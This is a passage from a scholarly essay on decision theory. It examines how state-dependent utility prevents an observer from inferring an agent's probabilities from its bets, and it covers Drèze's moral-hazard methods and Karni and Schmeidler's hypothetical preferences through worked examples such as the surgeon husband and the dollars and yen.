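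Savage's P5 deals with a related difficulty by excluding anyone who is indifferent among all acts, since such a person could have any beliefs. Demanding a strict preference within every possible event would exclude the devastated husband too, but it would contradict Savage's other postulates, which spread probability over infinitely many states and so make every single state null. Applied only to larger events, the demand would still prevent an agent from giving any of them a probability of zero. It would also exclude the husband without revealing his beliefs.

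The example of the downhearted husband shows that an observer cannot learn even the relative probabilities of non-null events from a person's choices. If null events were the only difficulty, the observer could learn those relative probabilities and would be missing only the total probability of the null events.

### Arrow on insurance and Rubin on coherence

Arrow met the problem while studying insurance, which moves a person's money from some states to others. In *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles*, Arrow (1973) dropped the assumption from his earlier work that the utility of income is the same in every state. Under that assumption, the best policy keeps the person's income from falling below some level. Without it, the best policy keeps marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, from rising above some level. If the insurance is fair, so that the expected payout equals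 the premium, the policy insures every state. A person might therefore want more or less income when ill than when well, depending on what money can do for them in each condition.

In the 1974 version of this work, Arrow assumed that the states had objective probabilities. He also held that, with state-dependent utility, observation cannot uniquely separate a person's tastes from their beliefs. The assumption makes the separation possible if the observer knows p(s) and knows that the person accepts it, because dividing the product by p(s) then gives the utility. Actuarial tables may be a reasonable source of p(s) for common risks such as illness, but they are much less useful for rare catastrophes, where insurers have little data and the buyer's beliefs may be quite different.

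Rubin approached the same fact from the foundations of statistics. In 1987 he published a deliberately weak set of axioms, which Wechsler (1991) summarizes in *Rationality in Rubin's Sense*. Rubin starts from a rule that picks a choice out of any set of actions, including random mixtures of them, whereas Savage starts from preferences between acts. One axiom, which Rubin called "nature isn't against you", requires a person who will face one of several problems, drawn at random, to settle each problem independently of the others. With some consistency and continuity conditions, this yields a utility function for choices made in a known state. A further axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, extends the result to choices made when the state is uncertain.

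The overall utility of an action is then a weighted sum of its utilities in the separate states:

U = Σ_s w(s) · U_s

The weights w(s) need not be probabilities. The scale of each U_s is arbitrary, because multiplying U_s by a positive number a(s) changes none of the choices the person would make if they knew the state. So even if the person has probabilities p(s), the weight on U_s is p(s) · a(s), and the axioms give no way to separate the two factors.

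Rubin explained this by comparing one person facing several states with a group of several people. To add up Ann's and Bob's utilities, we need to know how many units of Bob's utility equal one of Ann's, and we can't learn that from the choices each of them makes. Mr Smith as a husband and Mr Smith as a widower are like Ann and Bob. We know what each would choose and how the present Mr Smith trades one off against the other. But if he favours the husband, we can't tell whether that is because the husband is more likely to exist or because money means more to the husband.

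### Dollars and yen

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane published an example in 1990 with three states that differ in the exchange rate. A dollar buys 100 yen in one, 125 in another and 150 in the third. The agent has no unusual feelings about any state, values each extra dollar as much as the last, and can change money at the prevailing rate.

An observer first offers bets in dollars and finds that the agent is indifferent between $1 in any one state and $1 in any other. If a dollar is equally valuable in all three states, the agent must give each a probability of 1/3.

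Another observer offers bets in yen. The agent is indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third, because each sum is worth a dollar when it arrives. This observer assumes that a yen is equally valuable in all three states, so the probabilities must satisfy

q(1) · 100 = q(2) · 125 = q(3) · 150

The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 1/100 to 1/125 to 1/150, or 15 to 12 to 10. Dividing each of these numbers by their sum, 37, gives the last column of the table.

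| State | Yen to the dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1/3 = 0.3333 | 15/37 = 0.4054 |
| 2 | 125 | 1/3 = 0.3333 | 12/37 = 0.3243 |
| 3 | 150 | 1/3 = 0.3333 | 10/37 = 0.2703 |

Both observers' arithmetic is correct, and the agent has not changed its mind between the two sets of bets. Its choices satisfy the usual axioms in both currencies. The yen observer has rescaled the dollar observer's probabilities, with a(s) proportional to the dollar value of one yen. For the yen observer, a dollar is worth 100, 125 or 150 units of utility depending on the state. The three $1 bets are still equally good, because 0.4054 × 100, 0.3243 × 125 and 0.2703 × 150 all come to about 40.5.

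Savage's P3 and P4 rely on constant acts, but in this example whether an act is constant depends on the currency. An act that pays $1 in every state is constant in dollars, but it pays 100, 125 or 150 yen. An act that pays 100 yen in every state is constant in yen, but it pays $1, $0.80 or about $0.67. An observer's choice of which acts to treat as constant therefore determines the probabilities they attribute to the agent.

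If the agent lives in the United States and buys everything there, the dollar is a sensible unit, but an observer could not learn this from the agent's choices between acts. Even then, American prices may also differ between the three states, in which case a basket of groceries would be a better unit than either currency. The effect of changing the currency also depends on how the agent values money. If its utility were the logarithm of its wealth after the bet, and all that wealth came from the bet, changing the currency would only add a constant in each state, and both observers would infer the same probabilities. They would still agree only because they had assumed that utility did not depend on the state in any other way.

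Statisticians still have to guard against the same confusion. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, consider a physician choosing between an experimental drug and the standard treatment. They let the physician's utility depend on what would have happened under the treatment not given, so a death caused by the drug can count for more than a death the drug would have prevented. The physician does not know how a given patient would fare under each treatment, and this unknown is the state. A physician who avoids the drug may believe that it often kills patients who would otherwise have lived, or may give such deaths extra weight. Koch and colleagues warn that if utility and beliefs are both subjective they "may become confounded", and they cite both Aumann's exchange with Savage and Rubin's 1987 paper. To find a unique utility,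 they also have the decision-maker rank policies across different populations, because choices within one population are not enough.

### Is state-independence a harmless convention?

Many decision theorists know about the rescaling and keep the state-independent representation anyway. Edi Karni, an economist who has worked on the problem for decades, calls state-independence a "convention" in a passage that Baccelli quotes. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* likewise says that the axioms do not imply that constant acts have constant utility, and that this assumption has no behavioural content. This was meant as a criticism, but it can also serve as a defence. If no choice could ever be evidence against the convention, adopting it is as harmless as measuring temperature from the freezing point of water.

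The defence works if the aim is to predict choices. Both descriptions of the downhearted husband predict the same decision for every bet, at every stake. They still agree if a test result leads him to revise his probabilities by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each state by how likely the result was in that state, and the same multipliers apply to p and to q, so the two sets of products stay proportional. The simpler description is therefore enough to predict what he will buy or refuse, or to forecast what a network will do if that is all an operator wants. Rubin made a related point about people making their own decisions. In Wechsler's account, he held that a person can be coherent, and behave as a Bayesian, without separating utility from probability, because the product of the two is enough to act on.

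Baccelli still doubts that simplicity justifies the convention. Simplicity is a good reason to keep an assumption that a theory needs but that fits the data imperfectly. Here, no data bear on the assumption, and only the attempt to infer beliefs from bets depends on it. This argument seems right, but it also gives us a reason to think the convention is harmless outside that attempt.

The convention fails here because Mrs Smith asked about her chances, not what her husband would bet. Suppose he is a well-calibrated surgeon, so about half of the operations to which he gives a probability of 1/2 succeed. The description that gives him a probability of 2/3 predicts his bets perfectly but would mislead her about the operation. If she had decided to consent only if the chance of success was at least 60%, she would go ahead because of a figure he does not believe.

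An expert's feelings can mislead even more when the person asking does not know about them. Baccelli imagines an outsider who consults a local expert to forecast an election in a remote country. The expert believes that a certain candidate will win, but his victory would be such a disaster for her that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She is in the same position as the devastated husband, and the outsider would infer from her bets that the candidate is sure to lose.

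The convention also creates false disagreements. Suppose another surgeon, who has never met Mrs Smith and values money the same whether she lives or dies, also puts her chances at 1/2. The two surgeons agree, but an observer would infer 2/3 from Mr Smith's bets and 1/2 from his colleague's. Averaging the two would give 7/12, or about 58%, which neither surgeon believes. Consulting more of her relatives would push the average further from 1/2, and the bets alone would not reveal the reason.

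## 1958 onward: Drèze's solution, beliefs revealed by influence on events

In the examples so far, Mr Smith could bet on his wife's operation but could not make it safer. Drèze, who published Aumann's letter, had been working since the 1950s on agents who can change the probability of an event by acting. If Mr Smith can improve the odds, an observer can compare his bets at the old odds with his bets at the new ones, which gives an equation that bets at a single set of odds do not. Economists call this kind of influence moral hazard, after the insured homeowner who takes less care to prevent a fire.

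In *From Uncertainty to Macroeconomics and Back*, Dehez and Licandro (2005) interviewed Drèze about where the idea came from. His 1958 doctoral thesis at Columbia, on "partially controllable uncertainty", extended Savage's theory to agents whose preferences depend on the state and whose actions change its probability. The thesis dealt with only three states. In 1961 and 1987, he generalized the result to any number of states.

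An early application was road safety. In 1960 two French engineers were working out how much to spend on safer roads. They valued a life at the victim's future income but could not decide whether to subtract the victim's future consumption. Drèze thought the question exposed the flaw in the method, since people want to survive and consume. He proposed asking how much a person would pay to reduce their own chance of a fatal accident. Savage's theory could not handle this question, because money is worth a different amount to a person alive than dead, and because the payment changes the probability of dying.

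### Hidden influence and the wish to know early

In Drèze's *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences* (1987), the observer sees the agent's choices between bets but not the actions that change the odds, so the evidence of influence comes from the timing of information. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives the example of a manager who decides whether an employee is promoted. A coin toss determines whether she will receive $100 if the employee is promoted or $100 if the employee is not. She can collect the money for certain if she learns the result of the toss before making her decision, but has only an even chance if she learns it afterwards.

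The manager therefore wants to know early. Anscombe and Aumann had an axiom against this, which requires the agent not to care whether such a lottery takes place before or after the state occurs. Drèze weakened it so that the agent may prefer the earlier draw but never the later one. Together with the other axioms, this gives

V(f) = max_{π in Π} Σ_s π(s) · u(f(s), s)

where Π is the set of probability distributions that the agent believes it can bring about. For each bet, the agent brings about whichever distribution makes that bet most valuable.

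### Two bets, two actions and a coin toss

In 2018 Drèze published a simpler model, in which the observer can see the actions and pair any action with any bet. The value of taking action a while holding bet b is

V(a, b) = Σ_s π(s | a) · u(b(s), s) + v(a)

Here π(s | a) is the probability of state s if the agent takes action a, and v(a) is how appealing or unappealing the action itself is. The utility u may depend on the state but not on the action.

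Suppose Mr Smith can operate alone (action a) or have an experienced colleague assist him (action a′). The observer picks two bets, b and b′, and offers him a choice between two coin tosses.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | operate alone, hold b | operate with the colleague, hold b′ |
| Second toss | operate with the colleague, hold b | operate alone, hold b′ |

Each toss gives every action and every bet a chance of one half, so the two tosses differ only in which bet goes with which action. Suppose Mr Smith is indifferent between them. Then

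½V(a, b) + ½V(a′, b′) = ½V(a′, b) + ½V(a, b′)

and doubling both sides and rearranging gives

V(a, b) − V(a, b′) = V(a′, b) − V(a′, b′)

The left side no longer contains v(a), nor the right side v(a′), because each cancels. Let d(s) = u(b(s), s) − u(b′(s), s) be the utility he gains in state s by holding b instead of b′. State 1 is his wife's survival and state 2 her death. If he gives her a chance p of surviving when he operates alone and q when the colleague assists, the equation becomes

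p · d(1) + (1 − p) · d(2) = q · d(1) + (1 − q) · d(2)

(p − q) · [d(1) − d(2)] = 0

Since p and q differ, d(1) must equal d(2), so the gain from swapping bets is the same in both states. The observer has learned this without knowing p or q. Drèze calls the condition on the two bets "strong separability".

Suppose Mr Smith is the downhearted husband, who values $x at x if his wife lives and x/2 if she dies. He thinks her chance of survival is 0.5 if he operates alone and 0.7 if the colleague assists. Let b′ pay nothing and b pay $10 whatever happens. To him, b is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 if he operates alone and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 with the colleague, so he prefers the second toss, which pairs the money with the colleague. The observer then raises the sum that b pays if she dies. When it reaches $20, b is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 if he operates alone and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10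 = 10 with the colleague, so he becomes indifferent. The observer can infer that $10 if she lives must be worth as much to him as $20 if she dies.

The observer can now repeat the draw from numbered tickets with these matched prizes. A winning ticket pays $10 if she lives and $20 if she dies, so a draw with chance r of winning is worth 10r. When he operates alone, a bet that pays $10 if she lives is worth 5 to him, so he finds the two equally good at r = 1/2, which is his real probability that she lives. The earlier draw, whose winning ticket paid the same sum in both states, gave 2/3. With the colleague, the bet is worth 7 and the matched prizes give 0.7.

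The example has ignored that Mr Smith would much rather his wife lived, which gives him a strong reason to ask for the colleague. The method still works in this case. Each toss includes each action once, so this reason adds equally to the value of both tosses and does not affect the comparison.

### What the method still assumes

The rescaling that produced the false figure of 2/3 multiplies the two probabilities by 4/3 and 2/3, then divides each result by their total, A. A is 1 if Mr Smith operates alone and 0.7 × 4/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 17/15 with the colleague. The rescaling divides the values of the two actions by different numbers, so it can change how they compare. An observer who believed that Mr Smith values money equally in both states would have predicted every bet correctly, but would wrongly expect him to be indifferent between the tosses when b pays a flat $10. He isn't indifferent,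 because the money is worth more to him when his wife is more likely to live.

An observer could keep the false description by adding that money is worth 17/15 times as much to Mr Smith when the colleague assists. Drèze accepts this, and claims a unique answer only among descriptions in which the action does not change the utility of outcomes. Part of that restriction is testable, because it requires the agent to rank the prizes within a state in the same way whatever action it has taken. The other part, that the scale of the utilities also stays the same, is a convention, as state-independence was.

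It does seem a much better convention in this case. The colleague's help doesn't obviously affect what $10 is worth to a man whose wife has survived, whereas her death plainly affects what money is worth to him. But the convention could fail if the colleague charged a large fee, or if an AI agent's action changed its own context and therefore the weights on its values.

### The sailor and the weather forecast

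With more than two states, an agent who is indifferent between the two tosses for every pair of actions has gains that satisfy

Σ_s π(s | a) · d(s) = k for every action a

where k is the same number throughout. Equal gains, d(s) = k in every state, always solve these equations, because the probabilities for each action sum to one. They are the only solution if there are as many linearly independent probability vectors as states. A probability vector here is the list of the states' probabilities under one action, and the vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With two states, any two different vectors are enough.

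Drèze's own example is a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The storm may miss him, cause minor damage, or take down his mast. He can sail alone or take on a volunteer crew, who would make losing the mast less likely. Drèze gives almost no numbers, so those in the table are invented.

| State | Chance if alone | Chance with crew | Utility of an extra dollar | Matched payment |
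|---|---|---|---|---|
| No storm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $40 |
| Storm, minor damage | 0.3 | 0.45 | 2 | $20 |
| Storm, dismasting | 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 | $10 |

There are three states (no storm, minor damage and dismasting) but only two probability vectors, one with the crew and one without. The crew moves probability from dismasting to minor damage but has no effect on the storm. Coin tosses that pair crew and bets therefore show that $20 after minor damage is worth as much as $10 after dismasting. They don't show the value of money if no storm comes, because any payment in that state adds the same amount to both sides of the equation.

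Tomorrow's weather report supplies the third. Suppose it will show the storm heading either west, away from the route, or north, across it, and the weather office gives each a chance of 1/2. The observer offers the sailor a choice between a payment if the report is "west" and the matched payments of $20 or $10 if it is "north". The second offer is worth ½ × 40 = 20 to him, so he will find the first equally good when it pays $40. After the report he would face one of three linearly independent probability vectors: (1, 0, 0) if the storm goes west, (0, 0.6, 0.4) if it goes north and he sails alone, and (0, 0.9, 0.1) if it goes north and he has a crew. The observer can then recover his probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from ticket draws with prizes of $40, $20 and $10.

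If the two reports were not equally likely, the observer could still give the two offers equal chances of paying. With a chance of 2/3 for "west" and 1/3 for "north", the first offer would pay only if the report was "west" and a coin landed heads. This works only if the sailor accepts the weather office's figures. Drèze conjectured that the agent's own probabilities for the reports would also work, but noted that they would be harder to elicit. He acknowledged that few real situations would meet even the combined condition on actions and reports, and presented the condition as an account of what identification requires.

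### Karni's plans and constant-utility bets

Karni (2011), in *A theory of Bayesian decision making with action-dependent subjective probabilities*, had already combined actions with news in a more general way, and without outside probabilities for the news. Karni's agent chooses a plan, which specifies an action and a bet for each signal that might arrive. The 2008 draft, *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the example of a patient who awaits a cholesterol test. The test result is the signal, a diet is the action, and a health insurance policy is the bet. The patient's later health plays the part of the state, though Karni calls it an "effect" because the diet can change its probability. The value of a plan is

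Σ_x μ(x) · [Σ_θ π(θ | x, a_x) · u(b_x(θ), θ) + v(a_x)]

where μ(x) is the agent's own probability for signal x, θ is an effect, and a_x and b_x are the action and bet planned for that signal. The signal comes before the action, so μ(x) does not depend on the action.

To compare utilities across effects, Karni looks for bets whose payments make up for the difference between good and bad health. An agent who holds such a bet is equally well off in either case, so only the unpleasantness of the diet matters to the choice of whether to diet, and news about health doesn't affect it. If the strength of the agent's preference between actions stays the same whatever the news, the observer knows that the bet gives constant utility. Savage's convention that a constant sum of money has the same utility in every state then becomes a hypothesis that can be refuted by observing the agent's choices.

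This method relies on a strong assumption, that some payment can fully compensate the agent for each bad effect. That is reasonable for a broken arm, but probably no sum would leave Mr Smith as well off without his wife as with her. Drèze's method avoids this assumption because it matches gains in utility instead of levels. For example, giving a husband $10 and a widower $20 can raise their utility equally even if the widower is far more miserable. Drèze considered this the main advantage of his version for life insurance and dangerous jobs.

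*Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes* (Karni, 2013) goes further in letting actions affect utility. It allows the agent's attitude to risk to change with the action, as can happen when the action costs money and leaves the agent poorer. Drèze could not find a version of the coin-toss condition that worked in that case and left the question open.

### When the observer sees only the bets

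Karni's method and Drèze's method of 2018 both require the observer to know what the agent can do. Baccelli asks what happens in Savage's own framework, where the observer sees nothing but choices between bets and the agent may influence events in secret. Many theorists hold that Savage's framework cannot describe such an agent at all. To test this, Baccelli first assumes that actions cost nothing and that utility does not depend on the state. The agent then values each bet at

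V(f) = max_{π in Π} Σ_s π(s) · u(f(s))

The manager from the earlier example shows how such an agent differs from Savage's. She controls whether her own employee is promoted, and she assigns a fixed probability of 1/2 to a stranger in another department being promoted. She can choose between four bets.

| Who wins promotion | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger and employee | $50 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
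| Stranger only | $0 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Employee only | $40 | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| Neither | $30 | $30 | $100 | $100 |

Bets 1 and 2 pay the same if the stranger fails, and so do bets 3 and 4. Under Savage's P2, these shared payments should not affect preferences, so an agent who prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must prefer bet 3 to bet 4. With bet 1, the manager promotes her employee and receives $50 or $40. With bet 2, she does best by not promoting and receives $50 or $30, so she prefers bet 1. But with bet 4, she receives $50 or $100 if she does not promote, and bet 3 offers nothing as good, so she prefers bet 4. Her preferences violate P2 because the shared payments affect what she does. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (2023) finds the same effect in contracts with hidden effort. Mixing a contract with fixed pay makes the worker's pay depend less on output, which can change the effort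 the worker chooses.

Baccelli then noticed that replacing "min" with "max" in the worst-case rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 for cautious agents with several probability distributions gives the manager's formula. Suppose a cautious agent has no idea whether the employee will win promotion, and utility is proportional to money. This agent values a bet that pays $100 on promotion at 0, a bet that pays $100 against it at 0, and a hedge that pays $50 either way at 50. The manager values each of the two bets at 100, because she can make either of them pay, so she prefers either one to the hedge. By reversing the axiom that makes cautious agents like hedging, Baccelli obtained a full set of conditions for the manager's formula in Savage's framework.

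Savage's framework can describe hidden influence, but the observer may not recognize it, because the manager's bets look exactly like those of an optimist who has no influence, is unsure of the odds and always assumes the best. Baccelli points out that the two can be told apart when exerting influence lowers the manager's utility. Suppose each percentage point she adds to the chance of promotion lowers it by 0.2 units. She would then rather stake a $100 prize on her employee than on the stranger, by 80 to 50. If the bets pay $50 for a win and $40 otherwise, she prefers the stranger, by 45 to 40. This reversal violates P4, which the optimist satisfies.

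### Influence on every state is not enough

If utility may again depend on the state, an observer cannot always recover the agent's beliefs, even when the agent has hidden influence over events. Baccelli gives an example with three states, in which the agent can bring about any distribution of the form (p, 1 − 2p, p), so states 1 and 3 are always equally likely. Suppose we halve the probability of state 1 and double its utilities, and multiply the probability of state 3 by 3/2 and its utilities by 2/3. The new probabilities, (p/2, 1 − 2p, 3p/2), still sum to one. Every bet keeps its value at every p, so both descriptions predict the same choices. But in the second description, the agent thinks state 3 is three times as likely as state 1.

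This agent can influence the probability of every state. Drèze had treated that as equivalent to having enough linearly independent vectors, in work with Aldo Rustichini and again in 2018. Baccelli's example shows that it is a weaker condition, because all the vectors (p, 1 − 2p, p) are weighted sums of two of them. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that a set of multipliers, one for each state, leaves the choices unchanged exactly when the rescaled probabilities sum to the same total for every distribution in the set. In Baccelli's example the total is always 1, but for Mr Smith it was 1 or 17/15 depending on the colleague.

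Mononen finds that Drèze's identification theorems for hidden actions are incorrect as stated, because they need a "tight" representation, which includes no more probabilities than the choices require. Suppose Mr Smith can secretly set his wife's chances of surviving the operation anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and that her survival is worth 1,000 units of utility to him beyond any winnings. For bets of up to $100, he will always raise her chances to 0.7. He then bets exactly like a man who cannot influence the operation at all, so the observer again faces the problem that Rubin and Arrow raised. The value he places on her survival cancelled out in the coin tosses when the observer could see his actions, but it conceals his influence when the observer can't.

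Mononen also reaches a more hopeful conclusion about agents with no influence. If an agent has a set of probability distributions that varies in enough directions, and uses a rule such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's, an observer can often recover both the distributions and the utilities. Consider a buyer of health insurance who has no idea of the chance of injury and judges each policy by its worst case. The buyer will choose enough cover to be equally well off injured or healthy, and the purchase reveals which sums are equally good in the two states. Mononen therefore calls the failure under expected utility a "knife-edge case". But most decision theorists still take expected utility as their standard of rationality, and an observer would need to know that the agent departs from it in the required way.

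### Beliefs about the world and about one's own power

Baccelli's other objection applies even if the observer recovers Π exactly. Each distribution in Π gives the probabilities of the states if the agent acts in a particular way. Π therefore mixes the agent's beliefs about the world, which the observer wanted to learn, with its beliefs about its own influence on the world. Baccelli sees no principled way to extract from Π a single probability distribution that does not depend on the agent's actions, and concludes that one identification problem has replaced another.

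The objection is stronger for hidden actions than for observed ones. If Mrs Smith learns that her husband puts her chance at 0.5 when he operates alone and 0.7 with the colleague, she can decide whether to consent, and she may well insist on the colleague. If she learns only that he thinks he can bring about a chance between 0.5 and 0.7, she doesn't know which figure to use.

The method also does not apply if the state has already occurred, as *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) notes. A surgeon can improve the odds that an operation succeeds, but not the odds that a tumour removed last week was malignant. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) has the experimenter take the influential action instead of the agent, for example by lobbying an editor about a paper whose author is the subject of the experiment. The experimenter can then vary the odds at will,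 but only if the author has no ethical objection to lobbying, because otherwise the intervention changes the author's utilities as well as the odds.

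## 1980 onward: Karni's hypothetical preferences, and theories that give up separate beliefs

Drèze's methods work only if the agent has some power over events, and Mr Smith has none if another surgeon operates on his wife. For such cases, Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking the agent to rank situations that include the state, such as having $100 and a living wife, as well as ordinary bets. An observer can use the answers to work out how much money is worth to the agent in each state, and then infer the agent's probabilities from the bets. Other theorists don't try to separate probability from utility, because they think the product of the two is enough for most purposes.

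### A theorem in three steps

Karni and Schmeidler proved the main result in a 1980 working paper, *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*. A more general version appeared in a journal in 2016 under the same title.

The agent ranks acts like Anscombe and Aumann's, which assign a lottery to each state. As in their framework, von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms give each state its own value function, w(x, s). This function is the product of the probability p(s) and the utility u(x, s), but the ranking doesn't yet determine the two separately.

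The agent also ranks lotteries whose prizes are pairs of an outcome and a state. One such lottery gives a 60% chance of "$100 and she has lived" and a 40% chance of "$0 and she has died". Because the lottery gives the chances of the states, Mr Smith can evaluate it without judging how likely she is to survive the operation. A ranking of these lotteries is called a hypothetical preference. If the ranking satisfies the same axioms, it yields a utility u(x, s) with one scale and one zero point for all the states.

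**Linking the two rankings.** Take two acts that differ only in state s, and combine both with the same stipulated probabilities, all of them positive. This produces two lotteries over pairs. Karni and Schmeidler's consistency axiom requires the agent to rank the two lotteries in the same order as the two acts, unless the agent thinks s impossible. Within s, w and u are then expected-utility functions for the same ranking, so they can differ only in scale and zero point:

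w(x, s) = c(s) · u(x, s) + d(s)

The agent's probability for s is p(s) = c(s) / Σ_t c(t). The observer can find c(s) by dividing a gain in w by the same gain in u:

c(s) = [w(x, s) − w(y, s)] / [u(x, s) − u(y, s)]

In 1990 Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the example of dollars and yen, proved a similar theorem with a simpler consistency axiom. The axiom can be somewhat simpler because, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, whatever two lotteries share outside state s doesn't affect how the agent ranks them, so it is enough to compare lotteries in which s is certain.

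### The calculation for the downhearted husband

The downhearted husband thinks the operation has a probability of 1/2 of succeeding. For him, $100 has a utility of 100 if his wife lives and 50 if she dies, and we now add that her survival has a utility of 400 whatever he wins. The observer doesn't know his probability or his utilities.

The observer first asks him to choose between acts. As before, his choices show only that replacing $0 with $100 counts twice as much if she lives as if she dies, so the observer sets the two gains in w to 2 and 1.

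The observer then asks the man about pairs that combine a sum of money with his wife being alive or dead. The best pair is $100 with his wife alive, which gets utility 1, and the worst is $0 with his wife dead, which gets 0. He finds $100 with his wife dead exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best pair and a 90% chance of the worst. He finds $0 with his wife alive exactly as good as an 80% chance of the best pair and a 20% chance of the worst.

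| | She lives | She dies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in w from $0 to $100 | 2 | 1 |
| u of $100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| u of $0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gain in u from $0 to $100 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gain in w divided by gain in u | 10 | 10 |
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A second man might make the same bets because he thinks her survival twice as likely as her death and values money equally in both cases. If her survival is also worth 400 to him, he would rate $100 with his wife dead at 0.2. His gains in u are then equal, the last division gives 10 and 5, and his probability of her survival is 2/3. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives 2/3 for both men. Karni and Mongin's *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) notes that the two theorems can give different results in this way even when preferences look independent of the state, and argues that Karni and Schmeidler's probabilities are then the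 ones that represent the agent's beliefs.

Baccelli observes that an agent's answers can now confirm or refute state-independent utility. An agent's utility is state-independent if the agent is indifferent between the same outcome in any two states. This condition is stricter than Savage's method needs. The second man would much rather have $100 with his wife alive than $100 with his wife dead, yet Savage's method recovers his probabilities correctly because money adds the same utility for him in both states.

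Peter Fishburn had published a related theorem in 1973, in which the agent compares an act given one event with another act given a different event. It assumes that for any two events that do not overlap, some outcome in the worse event is at least as good as some outcome in the better one. The example in the table violates this assumption, since Mr Smith would rather have $0 with his wife alive than $100 with her dead. Karni and Schmeidler pointed out that the assumption also rules out many life insurance problems, the kind that had led them to the subject.

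### Impossible events and events that do not matter

Savage's theory cannot distinguish an event that the agent thinks impossible from one in which the agent doesn't care what it receives, but we can often distinguish them using hypothetical preferences. For example, one husband is certain that his wife will survive an operation. Another thinks his wife may die, but would be so devastated that money would mean nothing to him. Neither would pay anything for a bet that his wife will die. Asked to suppose that his wife has died, the first would still rather have $100 than nothing, but the second would be indifferent.

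| | Cares about outcomes in the event when it is stipulated | Does not care even then |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about outcomes in the event when choosing acts | Probability is positive | Consistency axiom excludes this |
| Does not care when choosing acts | Probability is zero | Probability is undetermined |

The method gives the confident husband a probability of zero for her death. For the devastated husband, the probability could be zero or anything up to but not including one. Hypothetical lotteries reveal how much worse he thinks his life would be without her, but every act gives him the same misery if she dies, so the misery cancels out of his choices and his probability stays undetermined. Someone who both thinks an event impossible and doesn't care what happens in it falls into the same cell of the table as the devastated husband, so the method can't fully separate the two conditions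 either.

The gap is limited. Suppose the operation may end in full recovery, partial recovery or death, and money matters to the husband only in the first two cases. The observer can then learn, for example, that he thinks full recovery is three times as likely as partial recovery, but not how likely he thinks either is. In general, according to the 2016 version of the theorem, the probability is unique conditional on the state being one in which the agent prefers some prizes to others.

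### Preferences that no choice could express

Karni and Schmeidler motivated hypothetical preferences with a football fan who must decide whether to watch a game in an open stadium or at home on television. A forecast of a 15% chance of rain turns each option into a lottery over pairs of location and weather. Going to the stadium, for example, becomes a 15% chance of sitting there in the rain and an 85% chance of sitting there in good weather. Before hearing the forecast, the fan can say which option would be better at 15%, and might decide to stay at home unless the chance of rain is below 10%.

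These comparisons are easy because both options have the same chance of rain. The theorem also requires the fan to compare watching in the stadium on a wet day with watching at home on a sunny one. Karni and Schmeidler conceded that it is hard to imagine anyone facing that choice.

Baccelli sorts the comparisons by the probabilities the lotteries stipulate. If both lotteries stipulate the agent's own probabilities, a preference between them is an ordinary choice between acts. If both stipulate the same probabilities but not the agent's own, the preference is a choice the agent would make if it held those beliefs. If the two lotteries stipulate different probabilities, no choice corresponds to the preference, since an agent always chooses with one set of beliefs. All the utilities in Mr Smith's table came from comparisons of this kind. He compared having $100 when his wife was certainly dead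 to a lottery in which she had a 10% chance of being alive, and nobody could offer him that choice.

In his reply to Aumann, Savage had also required something impossible, since he asked Mr Smith to rank acts that could never occur. Each of Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries describes something that could happen, and only the choice between them is impossible. This seems a real improvement, because people often make sensible judgements about choices they will never face, such as that they would rather be poor with a living spouse than rich without one.

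Karni and Schmeidler argued in their defence that people do sometimes reveal preferences between conflicting probabilities. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land chooses between two distributions of their own lifespan. They added that Savage's constant acts had drawn the same complaint. Baccelli reports that Karni and Mongin also asked whether ordinary preferences escape the criticisms made of hypothetical ones.

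The point about constant acts is fair, because Savage's theorem also depends on rankings that nobody will ever observe. The traveller is a weaker precedent, since the cancelled flight involves influence on events, which Drèze's methods already cover. The example lends some support to the idea that people have such preferences, but it doesn't help an observer find out what Mr Smith's are.

An observer who accepts these judgements as evidence could also just ask Mr Smith for his probability, as researchers now ask language models for theirs. Baccelli defends the method on the grounds that it still rests partly on real choices, so the beliefs it finds are ones the agent is ready to act on. But mistakes in the hypothetical answers distort the probabilities. If the downhearted husband misjudged his future and rated $100 with his wife dead at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the observer would compute a probability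 of 2/3 for her survival, and his bets would never reveal the error. The consistency axiom wouldn't reveal it either, because it compares his rankings within a state, and his mistake is about how the two states compare.

Baccelli thinks that any complete solution must go beyond choice in some such way when the agent can't influence the events. He describes an agent whose utility from $x is x, −x, √x and −√x in four different events. Theories that weaken P3 and P4 look for groups of states in which an agent ranks outcomes alike or has the same attitude to risk, and compare probabilities within those groups. This agent's preferences differ too much between events for that to work, and Baccelli conjectures that no method within Savage's framework could recover its beliefs. His conjecture covers only agents that maximize expected utility, so it does not conflict with Mononen's more hopeful result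 for cautious agents with several probability distributions.

### One stipulated probability instead of all of them

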